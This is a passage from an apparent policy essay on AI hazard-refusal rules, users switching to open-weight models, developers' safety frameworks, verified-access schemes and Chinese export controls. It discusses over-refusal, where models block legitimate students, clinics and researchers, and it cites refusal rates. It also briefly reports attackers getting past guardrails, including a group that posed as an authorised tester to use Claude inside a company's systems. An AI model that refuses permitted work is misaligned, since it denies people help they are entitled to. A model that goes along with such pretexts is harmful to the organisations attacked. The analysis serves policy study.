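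The test probably makes the filters look worse than they are in ordinary use, because it deliberately hides the dangers and uses routine tasks with alarming vocabulary. But a careful poisoner would hide the danger too. If he gets past the filter, he doesn't need another model, so exit mainly helps the antivenom researcher. In that case, exit does little harm to prevention because the rule wasn't preventing much.

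### Do determined attackers switch more readily?

People who think hazard rules backfire often assume that serious attackers will switch models while students and clinics put up with the refusals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) raises a similar worry that, in academic peer review, sophisticated participants may adapt to controls on AI while ordinary ones continue to suffer false alarms. This is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility.

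The best support comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, its chief analyst says Chinese hackers want Western models but find their guardrails much harder to bypass. They prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful, cheap and lightly guarded. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs of government-linked groups using DeepSeek throughout their operations. This is unusually direct evidence that safeguards influence attackers' choice of model, but the firm couldn't always identify which model was used, and the low cost would have attracted the groups anyway. The researchers had not recorded any attacks with the more powerful Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for the hackers.

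The same article describes attackers who kept using closed models. One group posed as an engineer testing a Taiwanese technology company's systems and used Claude to move around inside them. In Campbell and colleagues' older data, honest students who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't say so. These cases show that a determined attacker may be able to get around a rule without switching models, and that a legitimate user's explanation doesn't always help her. They don't show that lying works better than telling the truth, because they involve different models.

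Less skilled criminals seem to behave differently. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels. It found that offenders mostly adopted mainstream AI products, and that guardrails seemed to be limiting new kinds of harm. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had. The study leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime, and appeared in March 2026, before the strongest open-weight models came out.

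The claim is reasonably well supported for some state-linked hackers and poorly supported for ordinary criminals. There is almost no evidence about students and clinics to compare with either group. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. One is the time that attackers and defenders each need to find a substitute, and another is how often providers block legitimate defensive work and how long an exemption takes.

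Suppose again that 30 of the 90 dangerous requests come from capable groups, which switch readily, and 60 from novices, who mostly don't. Each request from a group carries 130 units of harm and each request from a novice carries 10, so the total is still 4,500. If the groups regain 80% of the help and the novices 10%, the rule still prevents 1,320 units. If legitimate users regain 80%, the ratio is 6.6, better than it was without any alternative. If legitimate users regain only 30%, it is about 1.9. The attackers behave identically in both cases, so whether exit makes the rule more proportionate depends just as much on how much help the students and clinics regain.

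An open-weight developer's choice of what to train could make displacement more or less equal between attackers and defenders. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the recent Chinese models with reduced hacking ability are also better at defence. If the two abilities can really be separated, a defender who switches to such a model would regain more than an attacker would. But attackers and defenders do overlapping work, so it is doubtful how large that difference can be.

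### What a favourable ratio leaves out

A ratio of 15.75 gives a developer a good reason for its rule, but it doesn't mean anyone has authorised the rule, just as being right about a poisoned well doesn't give a stranger authority. A good ratio would also meet only part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard for unelected institutions.

Somebody also has to choose the weights. If each dangerous request in the example counted for 10 units instead of 50, the original ratio would be 0.9 and the rule would do more harm than good. Better data could narrow the range, but Wintermute and colleagues point out that the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and governance norms. Developers aren't neutral judges of that level. Commey argues that a company can profit from restricting access whether or not this makes anyone safer, so it may restrict too much. A company that gains customers by publishing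 model weights may release too much, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

A ratio also doesn't show who bears the burden. When legitimate users regain 80% of the help, the 200 units still missing could be a small nuisance for a thousand people or a complete block for 200. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disease, many of them severe disorders in children, but not cases of autoimmune disease that began in adulthood. A children's clinic with no alternative would not be helped by researchers elsewhere having found one.

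If every dangerous user can switch to an open-weight model but the student with only a phone can't, the rule prevents nothing and still denies her help with her server logs. The developer therefore can't dismiss her complaint by saying that the rule is too weak to matter. Her complaint is stronger than before because her loss no longer protects anyone. The farmer may also have a complaint if the developer lets him believe that the rule still protects him.

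## How developers and governments respond to exit

When refused users can turn to an open-weight model, a developer may decide that its rule is no longer worth the trouble and loosen it. It may instead keep the rule but exempt legitimate users after checking their identity or purpose. Governments and open-weight developers can also cut off the alternative by withholding new models or making them less capable. These responses affect the farmer, the virologist and the student with only a phone very differently.

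### Loosening a rule because a rival has none

OpenAI has written down when it might loosen its safeguards. In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI considers what to do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. It could then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
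2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI introduced the clause in its post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says it is triggered when any frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That seems to cover published weights.

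The condition about overall risk is a test of marginal risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it is met. In the earlier example, where 95% of refused people switched and got 95% of the help elsewhere, a rule that blocked 90 of 100 dangerous attempts still averted about nine. OpenAI would have to decide whether nine more attempts are a meaningful increase.

Having to stay more protective than the other developer is a real limit on OpenAI if the rival is another closed model with a decent filter, but hardly a limit if the rival is an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove. OpenAI could weaken its biology filter a great deal and still be more protective than the open-weight model.

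Under the same framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also weighs the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are good enough. This is part of the ordinary review, so the group can presumably take a careless rival into account without meeting the four conditions or announcing anything.

The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI's May 2026 framework, written to comply with Californian and European law, makes no exception for careless rivals when it explains how the company decides whether to accept a risk, but it leaves the older framework in use. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the older framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that changes are coming but doesn't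 mention the clause. The changes it describes are all stricter, and they include monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version of its framework. In that version, the company wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. This shows that a developer can miss its own deadlines without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement yet.

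### What Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment had an exception for reckless rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how the exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act.

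In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

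Anthropic's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons are in the unconditional part of its policy. Anthropic commits there to maintaining or improving its current level of protection, so it can't use a strong new open-weight model to justify removing the biology filter. It can still change what the filter covers, as it did twice in 2026. But the policy has no threshold for hacking, so this commitment doesn't protect Anthropic's cyber rules in the same way.

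Anthropic considers marginal risk when it decides whether to go ahead with a model. If it concludes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, but wants to continue partly because its own share is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what competitors have already done. This partly addresses the problem of small increases in risk that nobody adds up.

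An appendix to the policy makes three commitments about competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it does. The third commitment is not limited to these models. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

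None of these commitments determines whether a model answers a virologist's questions. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards when it dropped its promise to pause. A company may lose its place among the leading developers if it stops training, but refusing a few questions about toxins does it very little harm. Anthropic found that it could run its biology safeguards on its own at reasonable cost. So rivals' rapid progress is a much better reason to keep training models than to loosen a hazard rule.

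OpenAI's 2025 clause covers safeguards of any kind within a category, so it doesn't make this distinction, but the company's more recent practice does. In November 2026 OpenAI described separate protections for containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and preventing misuse after release. Hazard rules mostly belong with the protections against misuse.

### How a ratchet could start

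A clause that lets one company weaken its safeguards in response to a reckless rival may be harmless. If several companies have such clauses, each can cite the others as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, and safeguards could decline across the industry without ever being restored.

Suppose three developers block 90%, 80% and 70% of dangerous requests, and each allows itself to drop to five points above its least protective rival. The first two drop to 75%. The third has no less protective rival to cite, so the process stops there. If the third developer instead argues that a cut of five points adds little to a risk that others already create, it drops to 65%, the other two follow to 70%, and it can make the same argument again. After six such cuts it blocks 40% and the others block 45%, though each company could truthfully say that its latest cut was small.

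An open-weight model makes the first version dangerous too. A downloaded model with its refusals removed blocks 0% from the start, so if it counts as the least protective rival, all three developers could drop to 5% at once.

There is little sign so far that developers have loosened refusals in response to rivals. Anthropic said it narrowed its biology filter to reduce false alarms, not in response to a rival, and OpenAI tightened its restrictions in August. The evidence is better for written policies. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, many of them using it as a model. Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They also point out that an exception for reckless rivals tempts a company to claim that the risk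 it adds is small when it isn't.

A minimum level of safeguards that doesn't depend on what others do, such as Anthropic's biology commitment, would stop the decline. So would a duty to restore safeguards after lowering them. OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards when a rival behaves badly, but doesn't require it to restore them if the rival improves. Anthropic's promise to try to match better safeguards encourages stronger protection, but applies only when copying them is affordable.

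Companies could still convince themselves that each small cut to their hazard rules was justified. An outside body could compare the whole industry's rules with those in force on a fixed date and add up the cuts. Without one, loosening the rules gives the virologist more freedom but exposes the farmer to more risk, which he learns about only afterwards, if at all.

### Letting legitimate users back in

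In its framework, OpenAI calls verified access "trust-based access". The safety argument is that the people admitted won't use the model to cause severe harm, so the model doesn't have to refuse them. Anthropic adopted a similar approach in October 2024. It still required models open to the general public to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards, but it could rely on access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users.

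| Scheme | What it provides | Who can get in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and for some customers GPT-6 Cyber | Approved customers doing authorised work such as testing a network by attacking it | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview | Selected organisations doing defensive security work | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.2 without Fable's biology blocks | Organisations that apply and pass | Anthropic |

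These schemes can be very useful to the people they admit. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. These are OpenAI's own figures. When OpenAI launched the model on 5 November, it admitted only selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. People outside the programme benefit when someone inside it reports a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, but they can't use the model to check their own systems.

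Anthropic's policy includes no way for researchers to appeal a rejected application. It does include several ways for staff to report breaches, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

The schemes also favour established organisations in certain countries. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, an average of at most about ten per country. This is a substantial expansion, but few hospitals in Nigeria, for example, can expect a place. Students have no company to vouch for them and may be ineligible as individuals.

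A government can also shut out people whom the developer has approved. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that the June 2026 US directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered all foreign persons, including those living in the United States. If Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners instead of taking both models offline for all customers. Better verification would have helped American users, but it would also have made it easier to exclude everyone else.

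Verified access and open-weight models may also help mostly the same people. In the earlier example, a rule blocks 1,000 legitimate requests a year and open-weight models answer 800 of them. If a verification scheme exempts 600 requests from laboratories that could already switch, it saves them some trouble, but the same 200 requests go unanswered. A much smaller scheme that exempted 100 requests from people who can't switch would cut the number of unanswered requests to 100. It would have to screen applicants well, though. Each dangerous request carries 50 units of expected harm, and an open-weight model already gives dangerous users 30% of the help, so each one wrongly exempted would add 35 units. Three such mistakes would cancel the benefit of the hundred exemptions.

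For prevention, exempting some users is clearly better than loosening the rule for everyone. It does less to solve the mandate problem, because the company that wrote the rule also decides who is exempt. An independent panel could hear appeals, or a university's biosafety committee could vouch for a student. Developers would lose some control over who gets access, and they might reasonably keep a veto for when they have specific evidence of danger.

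### China's draft export controls

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so the Chinese government could do more than anyone else to prevent exit. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and technology ministries proposed 40 additions to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of any large model that passes one of three thresholds (ChinaTalk, 2026).

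| Threshold | Where Chinese models stood in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None had reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four models since mid-2024 had, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Among the world's top ten | Hard to say, because rankings disagree and one narrow measure might be enough |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the restriction applies to models trained on "important data" that also have 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If training on such data is a separate requirement, the rule would cover fewer models than ChinaTalk suggests.

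The draft would not necessarily stop open-weight releases. It exempts technology that is already public, so nobody would have to withdraw GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The government also plans simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. These would not block any releases, but they would give the government a record of each one and an easy way to become stricter later. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

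Companies could also get around the thresholds by publishing large models before the rule is final, or by designing new ones with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

Users abroad could still reach a restricted model through an app or website, because the commerce ministry said the controls would not apply to those. But a model that Alibaba offers only that way is closed, so a toxicologist who left Claude for it would be subject to Alibaba's rule instead of Anthropic's.

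The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later Ding and Anderson still described the controls as a proposal, and there seems to be no final version yet.

### Why Chinese developers are holding back

Alibaba has kept back the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and the hacking ability of Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has been reduced. These developments would be encouraging if the companies had come to share the concerns behind American hazard rules. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

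The timing suggests government pressure also mattered. Ding and Anderson link the changes to the draft controls, which would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. In early November, China's economic planning agency also said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. A company that expects a ban has good reason to comply early, whatever it thinks of the danger. But Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for security work in August, two months before the draft, so the draft can't explain all of the changes.

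The government has several motives of its own. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including attacks on infrastructure by non-state groups. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on the most advanced models mainly as protection for intellectual property, although Chinese leaders don't treat that as separate from national security. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees advanced cyber abilities as strategic assets. If he is right, the government may want to keep these abilities for itself as much as it wants to keep them from criminals.

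Webster (2026) considered the question in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, two months before the draft appeared. He thought Beijing could easily stop companies from publishing weights but had so far chosen not to, because open models brought Chinese technology prestige and users around the world. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change this, since the government already watches its own internet closely. He thought cyber threats to Chinese interests were a more likely reason for a crackdown. The draft fits that prediction fairly well.

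Commercial motives are hardest to rule out in Alibaba's case. A company that keeps a model's weights private can charge everyone who uses the model, so withholding them could be profitable even if the model were harmless. Tencent gave up an ability that some customers might have paid for, which is better evidence of caution, or at least of fear of the regulator.

Tencent's reason for restraint affects how long the restraint will last. If it is worried about hackers, it will probably keep reducing these abilities even if the final rule is weak. If it is only complying with the government, it could stop as soon as the policy changes.

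### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Tencent's and Moonshot's cuts raise the possibility that an open-weight developer could have its own hazard rule. Training a model to refuse is a weak form of such a rule, but removing dangerous material from the training data can have a more lasting effect.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best when a developer removes most of a scientific field, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as a willingness to be offensive. In one study they describe, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only after a long training run and then have to start again. It is also unclear whether a model could work out some dangerous knowledge from the harmless material that remains.

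Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyber attacks from training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method can eliminate the risk.

Filtering training data can protect the farmer in a way few other rules can, because the protection stays with every copy of the model. It is also a blunter rule for researchers. The developer of a closed model can exempt a virologist from its filter, but a developer that has left virology out of a model's training data can't put it back for her alone. She may be able to train her own copy on the missing papers if she has the skill and equipment.

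A developer that filters its training data should publish roughly what it removed. Otherwise users may never find out that there was a rule, like a chemist who gets a vague answer and isn't told that a rule caused it. Users have not authorised this developer any more than they have authorised Anthropic, and its decision will affect everyone who uses the model for as long as copies exist.

### American and European measures

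The United States and the European Union have mostly regulated the companies that develop advanced models, not the publication of weights. Anthropic cites laws in California and New York, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, as examples of rules that require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These rules make careless releases easier to criticise, but they don't forbid companies from publishing models.

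The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese models have used about twice that many. Their developers would therefore have duties under the Act if they offered the models in Europe, even with open weights. Those duties would be harder to enforce against a company with no European office.

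The American government issued a rule on exporting advanced models in January 2025, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations that China has now proposed, but rescinded it that May. In June 2026 it restricted two specific models, both closed. For a few weeks, foreign researchers had better access to GLM, an open-weight model, than to Claude. The restriction was meant to limit dangerous abilities, but it gave some users a reason to move to models that nobody monitors.

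Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. For instance, a government could require companies that host such models to filter requests about weapons. That would affect the many people who rent access, but not a hacking group that runs the model on its own machines.

### What happens to legitimacy when the exit closes

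We can compare the responses using the same invented example of 1,000 legitimate requests and 90 dangerous ones. As before, legitimate users regain 80% of the help and dangerous users regain 30% while the exit is open.

| Response | Burden left | Harm still prevented | Harm prevented minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule and leave the exit open | 200 | 3,150 | 2,950 |
| Block half as many requests of each kind | 100 | 1,575 | 1,475 |
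| Exempt 100 requests from people who can't switch | 100 | 3,150 | 3,050 |
| Close the exit | 1,000 | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Close the exit and exempt 600 requests | 400 | 4,500 | 4,100 |

Closing the exit prevents the most harm here, but it multiplies the burden on legitimate users by five. The table also omits all other uses of the open-weight models, such as diagnoses in the farmer's local clinic. A real closure would be less complete, since people could keep using models they had already downloaded. Those models would gradually become worse substitutes for the best closed models, but they would remain just as useful for older kinds of attack.

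Better prevention makes the mandate problem worse. Once the exit to open-weight models is closed, Anthropic's refusal again decides whether the virologist's work goes ahead, and she loses the protection from domination that the alternative gave her. Verified access also matters far more. Exempting 600 requests from well-equipped laboratories achieved almost nothing while they could switch, but after the exit closes it saves them 600 units and gives whoever runs the scheme power over them. A developer that supports closing the exit should accept stronger duties to give reasons and hear appeals, because it can no longer tell people to go elsewhere.

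A state that uses law to stop people from switching to open-weight models may have an authority that no company has. The Chinese ministries at least published a draft and took comments for a month, which AI companies don't appear to do before they change a filter. But Chinese citizens can't vote out the government that will write the final rule, so its authority has little support under a standard of legitimacy that begins with the consent of democratic states. A law passed by the elected US Congress would have a stronger claim to legitimacy, at least over Americans.

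The people who lose access under American and Chinese export controls largely have no say in them. The June directive restricted foreigners but not Americans, and the Chinese draft would apply to what leaves China. A pharmacologist in Lagos is under neither government's authority, yet export controls affect her more than they affect most people who live under those governments.

A defender of national restrictions on AI models could argue that a country doesn't owe foreigners help with virology, just as a company doesn't owe it to its customers. That is reasonable if a foreign virologist can get help elsewhere. If the United States and China both restrict their best models, she probably can't, and two governments she didn't choose will decide what she can work on. The restrictions may still be justified, because an engineered virus could kill her too.

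A researcher in Nigeria could have some say in the hazard rules through her own government, if developers and the states that license them let it take part. A Nigerian regulator could inspect and certify her laboratory, and developers abroad could then give her access unless they had specific evidence against her. American and Chinese officials would have to trust an inspection they had not carried out. They already do this for some medicines and aircraft, but might well refuse to do it for pathogens.
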